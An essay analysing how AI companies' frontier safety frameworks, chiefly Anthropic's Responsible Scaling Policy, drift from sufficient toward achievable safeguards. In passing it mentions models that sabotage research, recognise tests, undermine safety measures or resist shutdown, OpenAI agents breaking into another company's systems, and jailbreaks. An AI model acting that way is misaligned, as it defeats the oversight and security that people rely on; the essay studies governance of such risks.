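# Why safety requirements written years before a capability arrives drift toward what is achievable

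## What it means to write a safety requirement before the capability exists

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of rules for AI models that it had not yet built. It was the first frontier safety framework, a document in which an AI company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply when those capabilities appear. By the time Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar documents, and governments in California, New York and the European Union had started to require them.

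Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the US government's graded rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Each ASL pairs a description of what a model can do with the safeguards such a model needs. Anthropic pointed out that the analogy is weak at the higher levels. The highest biosafety levels cover particular pathogens that exist today, so the people writing those rules can study them, whereas the higher ASLs cover systems nobody has made. Anthropic compared the job to "building the airplane while flying it" and wrote out only ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for the next step up. It promised to define tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. It also published a guess at ASL-4 but warned that the final version would probably look quite different.

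Whoever writes a safety requirement before the capability exists can work out how much protection would contain the danger, or can require only as much protection as they expect to have by then. Companies that write frontier safety frameworks also have to follow them, so they have a reason to choose the second, easier approach or to move toward it later. How often this happens is an empirical question, and answering it requires a clear idea of what such a requirement contains.

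### The parts of an if-then commitment

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of chemical and biological weapons, where an AI model could stand in for the human expert whom a would-be terrorist lacks. Few people know how to make such weapons and fewer want to, and a model that gave expert advice to anyone would remove the knowledge barrier.

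The capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In the example, a model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent. The notes don't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

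A conclusive test of the capability would have novices try to make a real weapon, some with the model and some without, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive. In 2024 most developers used the cheaper method of asking the model questions that were easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably below the threshold, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because the model may still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. Developers can allow for this by leaving a buffer and acting once the tests suggest that the capability is near.

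The example requires two safeguards. The company may offer the model to users only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice, and it must store the model's weights so that a terrorist group is highly unlikely to obtain them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can remove the training that makes the model refuse. A company without these safeguards should neither deploy nor store such a model, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

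Anthropic used the same parts in 2023 and put numbers on some of them. It would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If a test triggered and the safeguards were missing, it would stop training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had advised on the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, METR's own description of the idea, adds accountability, meaning that outsiders should be able to check that a company keeps its commitments, and changes to the policy should not be rushed or opaque.

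A demanding safety requirement is expensive when a company promises to pause if it can't meet it. The company is betting that it can build the safeguard in time, and it can improve its odds by working faster or by weakening the requirement.

### Sufficient and achievable standards

A sufficient standard is based on what would keep the risk acceptably low, however hard it is to meet. An achievable standard is based on what the organisation bound by it expects to be able to do. The two may coincide, but when they do not, a sufficient standard requires the company to stop, while an achievable one lets it carry on with a risk it has not contained.

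Theft of model weights shows the difference because the field has a common scale for security against it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, based the scale on what attackers can do in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and, with the help of experts, scored how feasible each method was for each class. It then placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against.

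| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

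*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that works with security staff from AI companies, compares an SL5 attack to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The scale ranks levels of protection but, as RAND states, does not specify how much protection a given model needs. When RAND extended the approach in July 2026 to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, it called the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. Feasibility had some influence even here, since RAND left measures that needed novel research off its SL5 list. Calling a requirement "sufficient" therefore describes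 how it was derived and does not guarantee that it is right.

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, still held in 2025 that the United States was years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable of those states. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It leaves open whether private employers can vet staff well enough, and whether anyone can secure the long-distance links between data centres.

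In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run models after training, and concluded that organisations can build them today with proven technologies. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The blanket claim that SL5 is "not possible" is therefore out of date. But for a company that wants to train frontier models and let hundreds of researchers experiment on them, SL5 is still a goal for later in the decade.

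Proposed security standards differ even for the same threat. If a model that can automate AI research were stolen, a rival could use it to build still stronger systems. In 2023 METR thought such a capability might call for protection "very far from what can be achieved today", and suggested that a framework could commit to an indefinite pause until that protection existed. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL4 for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams at comparable cost, and adds that the whole industry must take this on. Google accepts in the same passage that security at this level may slow innovation substantially, and nobody has shown that SL4 would fail, so it is too early to conclude that SL5 is the sufficient standard and SL4 only the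 achievable one.

Google grants that a model able to assist greatly with cyberattacks might interest well-resourced states, which on RAND's scale points to SL4 or SL5. But it recommends "Security level 2+", meaning SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. One of its reasons is that automated defences and social adaptation could blunt the harm from a stolen model. This is an argument that a lower level is enough, and a cyber-defence expert could check it. The other reason is that higher security would hold back innovation, which has no bearing on whether a state would get in. Because Google weighs innovation against security, the level it recommends is no longer a sufficient standard in the sense used here, though such weighing is a respectable way to make policy and differs from asking only what is achievable.

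### Drift and learning

A requirement drifts when its text, its trigger or its interpretation moves from what would be sufficient toward what is achievable, without new evidence that less is enough. Drift can begin at drafting, when the organization writing the requirement chooses a weaker safeguard than its own view of the threat supports. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 announcement that it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that compliance was easy, but decided against this because it would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Drift can also happen in a later revision, though readers can then at least compare the two versions. In the same announcement, Anthropic limited its unilateral promises to ones it considered "difficult but still achievable".

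The other two ways a requirement can drift don't involve changing its text. One is through the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It said it had applied the safeguards as a precaution in such cases. A company under more pressure could decide from the same results that its model had not reached the threshold, without breaking any rule.

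The last way a requirement can drift is through how its words are interpreted when it takes effect. In 2023 Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be "unlikely" to steal an ASL-3 model and that states could not do so without "significant expense", but it attached no figure to either term. Google ties its security levels to RAND's goals and explicitly not to RAND's lists of concrete measures. This follows RAND's own advice, since RAND never meant the lists as a compliance regime, but it also means that two companies could both claim level 3 with quite different security measures.

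Requirements also move upward. Google's earlier frameworks recommended SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, and Nevo objected that this would stop neither criminal syndicates nor insiders. The April 2026 version raised the level to SL2+. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed this as an improvement. Requirements in weapons programmes often grow after the start, which is known as requirements creep. Some reductions are corrections, because the first version rested on guesses.

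Three questions help to separate drift from learning. Was there new evidence that a weaker standard is enough? Was that evidence published? Would the organisation have made the change if the old standard had been easy to meet?

Answering the first question requires a particular kind of evidence. Anthropic made the distinction well in a footnote to its 2023 policy. A model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available anyway. It could not drop just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that would invite a "race to the bottom". By the same logic, RAND's remark that SL5 was not possible cannot show that a lower requirement is sufficient, because the remark is about defenders' limits, which have no bearing on how capable attackers are.

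Without publication, outsiders cannot tell a finding from an excuse, but details of a biological threat may be too dangerous to publish. A newly drafted requirement has no earlier standard to compare it with, so the best substitute is the author's own published account of the threat, if there is one.

The third question is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. Timing offers a clue, as Anthropic's 2023 procedure shows. If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, the company would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause and examine whether the test had been "overly conservative". If so, it could write a new test, update the policy with the board's approval, and then resume. Early tests are crude and such a review might well be right, but the procedure called for one only when the company would otherwise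 have to stay paused.

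## How authors who must obey a rule choose its wording

A company that publishes a strict safety requirement immediately gets credit from employees, regulators and critics. It pays for the safeguard only when a model reaches the threshold, which may take years, and only if the requirement still binds the company by then. The company may rewrite the requirement before that, or may have included an escape clause that lets it lower its safeguards in stated circumstances, usually when competitors lack them. The drafter therefore weighs a certain benefit now against an uncertain cost later, and the choice of wording depends largely on how likely the drafter thinks it is that the requirement will still bind the company.

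### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers shows how much that likelihood can matter. A drafter chooses a strictness s, where zero means no requirement at all. Strictness earns 2s in credit. The expected cost is k times s squared, because the first security measures are cheap and the last ones can mean rebuilding a data centre. The factor k is the chance that the text binds multiplied by the weight the drafter gives to cost. The drafter's net gain is:

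2s − ks²

Each further unit of strictness adds 2 to the credit and roughly 2ks to the cost. The net gain is largest when these two increases are equal, at a strictness of s = 1/k. Suppose a strictness of 5 is enough to contain the danger.

| k | Strictness the drafter chooses | Compared with the sufficient level of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | Twice as strict as necessary |
| 0.2 | 5 | Sufficient |
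| 0.5 | 2 | Less than half of what is necessary |

The danger doesn't influence any of these choices, so the drafter whose k is 0.2 writes a sufficient standard by luck. A drafter who also cared about the danger would get some extra reward for reaching 5, and so would choose a higher standard when k is 0.5.

As the capability comes closer, a drafter who wrote 10 when k was 0.1 realises that the requirement will probably bind after all, and k rises to 0.5. Keeping the requirement at 10 now brings a benefit of 20 and a burden of 50, while cutting it to 2 brings a benefit of 4 and a burden of 2, so the drafter cuts it. This counts as drift because the drafter has learned nothing new about the danger.

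An escape clause makes the text less likely to bind, and so does vague wording. If a clause brings k down from 0.5 to 0.2, the best choice rises from 2 to 5. The published standard gets stricter, but the public is no better protected. When the weight on cost is 1, k is simply the chance that the text binds, and that chance multiplied by the chosen strictness always comes to 1: a 10 percent chance of 10, a 20 percent chance of 5 or a 50 percent chance of 2. (The exact tie comes from the shape of the curves, and a steeper cost curve would break it.)

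The model predicts that drafters tend to promise a lot when a requirement is far off and not really binding, because much can change before anyone has to meet it. If the requirement is far off but will bind them, they tend to promise little or write vaguely, because they can't foresee how hard it will be to meet and won't be able to get out of it. A precise and demanding requirement from a company that expected to be held to it, with no way out, would count against the model.

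The model fits best where outsiders take a framework at face value. If they instead discounted the credit they give by the chance that the text would bind, that chance would reduce the credit and the expected burden of compliance by the same proportion, and distance would no longer encourage high promises.

### Research on distant choices

People may also give less weight to difficulty when a task is further in the future. In *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions*, the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope (1998) separated how much people want an outcome from how easily they can get it. In one experiment, they asked students about course assignments that differed in interest and difficulty. Interest mattered more when the assignment was about two months away, and difficulty mattered more when it was a week away. A drafter with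 the same habit would think hard about what a future safeguard should achieve and much less about how to build it.

Evidence for the wider theory is mixed. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, pooled 267 experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on how abstractly people think and on the judgments that follow. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) then corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and concluded that the literature had substantially overestimated the effects. Students choosing homework are also a poor stand-in for a committee of lawyers, engineers and executives, where it is usually somebody's job to ask about cost. The drafting model doesn't depend on this research, though, because a drafter without this bias would still promise more when the promise is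 unlikely to hold.

### What companies have written

Companies revise their frameworks often, so the date of each text matters. Google published four editions in 23 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*), and the April 2026 edition was still the newest in late September. Anthropic issued three new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between the end of April and early July 2026, and the last of these was still current in early December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but the company was still applying it in September 2026 while working on a new framework for training. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* date from February 2025, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* from August 2025.

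METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which of twelve company policies include a condition for halting development. It lists one for every company below except Amazon and xAI.

| Company and date | Highest level named | Are its safeguards specified? | Terms | What lets the company do less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | AI that can replace any of its AI research teams | As a security goal (SL4) with examples | Recommendation for the whole field | Google may judge lower security adequate, for example if it matches that of comparable models |
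| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical", in three areas | No | Halt development until OpenAI has specified them | OpenAI may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry recommendations in the main text, ASLs in an appendix | As recommendations, with Anthropic's own goals in a roadmap | Recommendations and changeable goals | A separate appendix covers commitments related to competitors |
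| Meta, February 2025 | "Critical" | In general terms | Stop development and protect the model as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | The level applies only if the model would uniquely enable the attack |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "Critical" | In general terms | Pause if Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce a risk | Microsoft judges what is sufficient |
| Amazon, February 2025 | One critical threshold in each area | In general terms | No deployment without appropriate safeguards | Amazon judges what is appropriate |
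| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on test scores instead of a series of levels | Partly | Keep scores within the limits before deployment | METR lists no halting condition |

No company in the table commits to precise safeguards for its highest level without leaving itself a way out, as the model predicts for texts whose authors take them seriously. Meta came closest to explicitly writing an achievable standard, because it promises to protect a critical model only as far as it can manage and afford.

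However, ignorance about future models would produce much the same table. Google writes that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the capability level. That is reasonable for a system nobody has built. Ignorance explains the escape clauses less well, because a company can promise to ignore what its competitors do without knowing anything about future models.

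OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may do this only if the overall level of risk does not increase. This condition narrows the clause, but OpenAI must itself judge whether reducing its safeguards would add to the danger a rival has already created, at a time when stricter safeguards would put it at a disadvantage.

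METR's tally offers another rough test. All twelve policies include some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy, so every company reserved the right to revise its own. Nine say how often the company will evaluate its models, and only seven deal with drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests. Eight policies, but not the other four, have a halting condition, which METR defines as a commitment to stop development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. The tally records only whether an element is present, so a weak halting condition counts as much as a strong one. Still, two thirds of the companies made the most demanding promise on the list when they could have left it out.

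Feasibility can also shape a requirement before anyone has set its level. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, severe and new, its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI can measure the capability behind it. Dangers that don't meet all five criteria go on a list of "Research Categories", which includes nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI gives potential responses for these, such as heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government. A threshold that nobody can measure would never trigger anything, so requiring measurability makes sense for an if-then commitment. But a serious danger can then go without a firm requirement because the tests for it are immature.

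The model's second prediction is easiest to test where laws have begun to make frameworks enforceable. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation, including the internal practices that go beyond the law. A drafter who worried about being bound would also put the more ambitious material in the voluntary document. But the legal document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas that OpenAI tracks in its voluntary framework, so legal duties seem to have widened the list of dangers.

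### Google's recommendations for the whole industry

Google sets each "critical capability level" by first identifying the foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then working out the smallest set of abilities each would require. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to show when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level, an internal body has to accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated use. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

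Google recommends a security level for each critical level and describes it as the minimum that the frontier AI field should apply to such models. It adds that the recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If five companies have equally dangerous models and one has poor security, a thief will go to that one, and the other four will have spent a great deal for little public benefit.

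A strict recommendation places little burden on a developer that does not have to meet it alone. Google can recommend SL4 for a model that automates AI research without saying that it will reach SL4 if the rest of the field does not. Under its rules for accepting risk, a model that has reached a critical level may go ahead if its security meets the recommendation, or if Google otherwise judges the security adequate. It could do so, for example, because the protection matches what other companies apply to similar models, or because the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If every developer justified its security by pointing to the others, the whole field could settle well below Google's recommendation.

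Google also writes that its security may often exceed the recommended levels. This is quite possible given the company's experience, but outsiders have little way to check. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Google's published reasons show what it took into account. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons it recommends SL2+ because the people who would gain most from a stolen model have low to medium resources and probably couldn't mount a theft of the kind RAND expects from its third class of attackers. This is an argument about the threat. It leaves a gap, because a more capable thief might steal the model and leak it, and Google itself says that a leak could be highly damaging. For each of the other four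 critical levels, Google mentions the cost to innovation:

| Critical level | Recommended security | How Google treats the cost to innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | SL2+ | Higher security is probably not worth the cost |
| Harmful manipulation | SL2+ | Slower harm and social defences count against costly security |
| Acceleration of AI research | SL3 | The weights matter less without the surrounding systems, which counts against costly security |
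| Automation of AI research | SL4 | Exceptional security is worth a substantial cost |

The pattern fits a company that weighs danger against the burden of precautions and accepts a heavy burden when it thinks the danger is extreme. It fits the drafting model less well. If making recommendations puts so little burden on Google, the model predicts high levels throughout, but most of these are modest. Perhaps Google expects regulators or the public to hold it to the recommendations eventually, which would raise k. Or it may believe that these levels are right.

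### Studies of the wording

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Nearly all the companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate and specified no capability thresholds at which they would pause development. Few searched systematically for unknown risks.

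The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found across the twelve documents would score 52 percent, 17 points more than the best single framework. At least one AI company had accepted each of those practices, so companies had stopped well below what their own industry had shown it was willing to write down. It is less certain that one company could adopt all the practices at once. The scores also measure how closely a text follows the norms of other industries, and a company with a poor document may have good safeguards. The grades predate the 2026 versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks.

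*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) applies affordance analysis to a single policy. This method, from the study of technology, identifies what an object makes easy or difficult for its users. For a policy, that means sorting provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. The researchers then compared the results with a large catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT.

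They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encourages OpenAI to deploy models with what they call "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. The last finding rests on who decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at its High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards would do that, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee. The strictness of the promise therefore depends on what the leadership accepts as sufficient when the time comes.

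The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reached a similar view. Its author thought the new version explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the sections on safeguards barely specified how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the author concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

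Neither reading lets us predict what a company will do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, after OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and estimated that new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It accepted these delays and the extra computing even though its framework, according to Coggins and colleagues, guarantees nothing. But OpenAI acted after an incident had made the danger hard to ignore, and a written requirement is supposed to work before that happens.

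### Where Anthropic's first goals came from

Anthropic's early policy is the best evidence against the idea that authors bound by their own rules write down only what they can achieve. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version set out the safeguards that would be needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The policy kept this form for more than two years. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

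Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote such policies, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. He says the original goals came from abstract views of what would make the risk low, with no attempt to balance ambition against achievability. He assumed companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would object to anything impossible. He also thought some goals might prove easier than they looked. Protecting model weights from states already seemed unachievable to him if powerful AI came very soon, but he thought it useful to agree that such protection was desirable and to start working toward it.

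By this account, Karnofsky was aiming for a sufficient standard while suspecting that part of it was unachievable. He gave the account more than two years later, while defending a policy that dropped the old commitments, and he had an interest in presenting the early goals as a first attempt. But the account fits the text of the first policy, and his admission of a misjudgment makes it more credible.

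It also fits much of the drafting model. Karnofsky expected the first policy to go through many revisions and did not foresee that people would treat it as a set of hard unilateral promises. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design if he had expected changes to meet so much resistance. In the model's terms, he wrote for a low k and would have chosen a lower s if he had expected a higher k. His motive was different from the one in the model, since he wanted to spur companies on and build agreement about the risks, and he does not mention public credit. But bindingness had the same effect on ambition. At Anthropic, then, the move from sufficient to achievable requirements began after the first draft.

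## How Anthropic's safeguard requirements changed as the capabilities approached

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026 and published a changelog with its reasons, so readers can follow a safeguard from a distant promise to a rule in force. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest. Four of the eight revisions made the main changes to the safeguards:

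| Version | Earlier requirement | New requirement | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | ASL-3 security: non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and states can do so only at significant expense | Strong protection against most attackers, but not against states that specifically target Anthropic | The model should add little to the harm those states can already do |
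| 2.0, October 2024 | ASL-3 deployment: world-class experts fail to extract information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract such help "consistently" | Requirements that focus on outcomes let safeguards adapt |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If safeguards are missing, pause training | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights; train no equally capable model until security is ready | A more flexible and nuanced approach |
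| 2.1, March 2025 | AI that can replace an entry-level researcher: at least ASL-3 security, with protection against states expected | ASL-3 security, plus a case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable | More detail about each threshold |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers insiders, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | It no longer covers insiders with access to systems that process weights, or any insider compromised by a state | The relevant threats don't depend on theft by these people |
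| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Company plans and public goals, with separate recommendations for the whole industry | If one company paused alone, the world could be less safe |

The later revisions mostly concern other matters. Anthropic's update log and *Risk Report* (2026) list new definitions of capability thresholds and new rules for reporting and outside review.

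In almost every row, the requirement became easier to meet. Such a change isn't necessarily drift, because Anthropic may have had new evidence that less protection was enough.

### The first revision of ASL-3

In 2023 Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and they came into force 20 months later. Even the first version did not require Anthropic to keep dangerous capabilities from states or from about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic left that to higher levels, but it did promise that a state would have to spend heavily to steal an ASL-3 model.

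Anthropic dropped that promise in October 2024, when it replaced the general aim with a list of attackers. The standard now covered activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, for example by using new methods of attack or recruiting an insider. Anthropic called this a clarification and said further testing "should confirm" that the model would not help such attackers much.

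The argument rightly considers what an attacker would gain. A state with its own weapons scientists has little use for a model that can guide someone with an undergraduate degree. The policy made the exclusion depend on evidence that was still to come. Before deploying an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the next set of thresholds. In March 2025 it added a suitable threshold, for models that give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The argument leaves out a state that steals a model and then leaks it or passes it on. But no model was about to trigger ASL-3 in October 2024, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic narrowed the scope to avoid a pause.

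The change to the deployment test is harder to judge. The first version required that world-class experts fail to get dangerous help from the model after spending at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject. The second version tested whether realistic attackers could get such help consistently, and whether it would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other tools. This may be a better measure of danger, because an occasional useful answer is far from enough to build a weapon. It is also easier to pass, and Anthropic set no minimum hours or pass mark. Anthropic said the right mark depends on other defences, such as how quickly it can detect and fix a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. That is a reasonable argument for the design, but it isn't evidence that the weaker test is enough.

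The new rule for missing safeguards required interim measures to give the same level of assurance as the full standard, so it was no weaker as written, but its effect depended heavily on who judged the measures equivalent. Anthropic gave that decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who would share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic also wrote that stronger restrictions, such as deleting weights, "should rarely be necessary".

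A smaller change in 2024 is a clear case of drift, although it concerned testing rather than a safeguard. Anthropic had aimed in 2023 for a sixfold safety margin. It later reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, and it dropped the number. This was drift because the difficulty of measuring a margin has no bearing on how large a margin is safe. Anthropic disclosed the shortfall itself and said the risk was minimal at the time.

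The March 2025 revision relaxed the security expected for one capability and tightened it for another. Version 2.0 had a single threshold for AI that could either replace an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. It required at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected that protection against states would also prove necessary, "especially" for dramatic acceleration. In version 2.1 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model that could replace the researcher now needed only ASL-3 security and a written case about its goals. For dramatic acceleration, protection against states became a minimum. The commitment thus became firmer for the more distant capability and weaker for the nearer one, much as the drafting model would predict. A simpler explanation is that replacing a junior researcher is less dangerous than doubling the speed of AI progress, so a rule that treated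 them alike was crude.

### The insider exclusion

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in which it had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the new text, it promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

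The terms "basic" and "sophisticated" describe an insider's access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. A basic insider has no access to those systems. The standard still covered basic insiders but no longer covered sophisticated ones, who would find theft easiest. On RAND's scale, protection against a company's own insiders is part of SL3.

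Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two capabilities that required ASL-3 security. For a model that helps people make biological weapons, it said the danger comes from large numbers of people using the model without safeguards. Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, a more likely cause of this than theft. It added that the few employees able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. For a model that can do a junior researcher's job, it said the main danger was that the model might sabotage the company's work, which security against thieves does little to prevent.

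The second reason is persuasive. The first has a gap, because a single employee who copied the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after noticing it, but it can't recall published weights. Having few potential thieves does make such a leak less likely, but Anthropic did not publish an estimate of their number or of the remaining probability.

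Critics focused on the timing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected on the forum LessWrong that a company should not lower a safety requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. The changelog does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. But Anthropic's reasons for the change were as true in October 2024, when the standard still covered most insiders, as in May 2025, and it reported no new finding about insiders between those dates.

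Anthropic's earlier plans make it seem less likely that the change came from learning something new about threats. In October 2024, it published a non-binding description of its future ASL-3 security. It planned to replace standing high-level access to model weights with temporary access that required a justification and a colleague's approval. These controls were aimed at the same people the May footnote excluded. Anthropic may well have put the controls in place, and it promised to keep strengthening protection against insiders. But after May, it could declare the standard met without showing that the controls would stop those people.

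Anthropic therefore published an argument but no new evidence, and it made the change when the old wording would have started to constrain it. Of all the revisions before 2026, this one best fits the definition of drift. If Anthropic was right about jailbreaks, the practical effect may be small, because most of the danger would then come from deployment, and the ASL-3 deployment requirements did not change.

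### What the higher levels would have demanded

ASL-3 required security that a well-run company could build. Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 went much further, saying that stealing the model should be prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself. Anthropic suggested physical security like that of intelligence agencies, software protection fit for top-secret material, and external audits. It expected this to require new security research and "multiple years of advance planning".

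ASL-4 also called for an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe of its own accord. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, isn't enough to make this case, because a model may recognise a test. Anthropic wrote that the case would depend on progress in understanding how models work internally and in training them to have the right goals. In 2023 it said that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally impossible to give.

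Anthropic never defined ASL-5, but it thought that a model able to fully automate scientific research, or to survive a concerted human effort to stop it, might belong above ASL-4. By 2025 it required at least ASL-4 security for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and expected that a higher standard might be necessary.

Karnofsky thought these levels were out of reach without a long pause. Under the policy, if a company learns during training that a model needs protection against states, and that protection takes years to build, the company has to pause for years. It could avoid this only by starting the security work long before anyone knew when the capability would arrive. The affirmative case is even harder to schedule because it depends on research that may not succeed.

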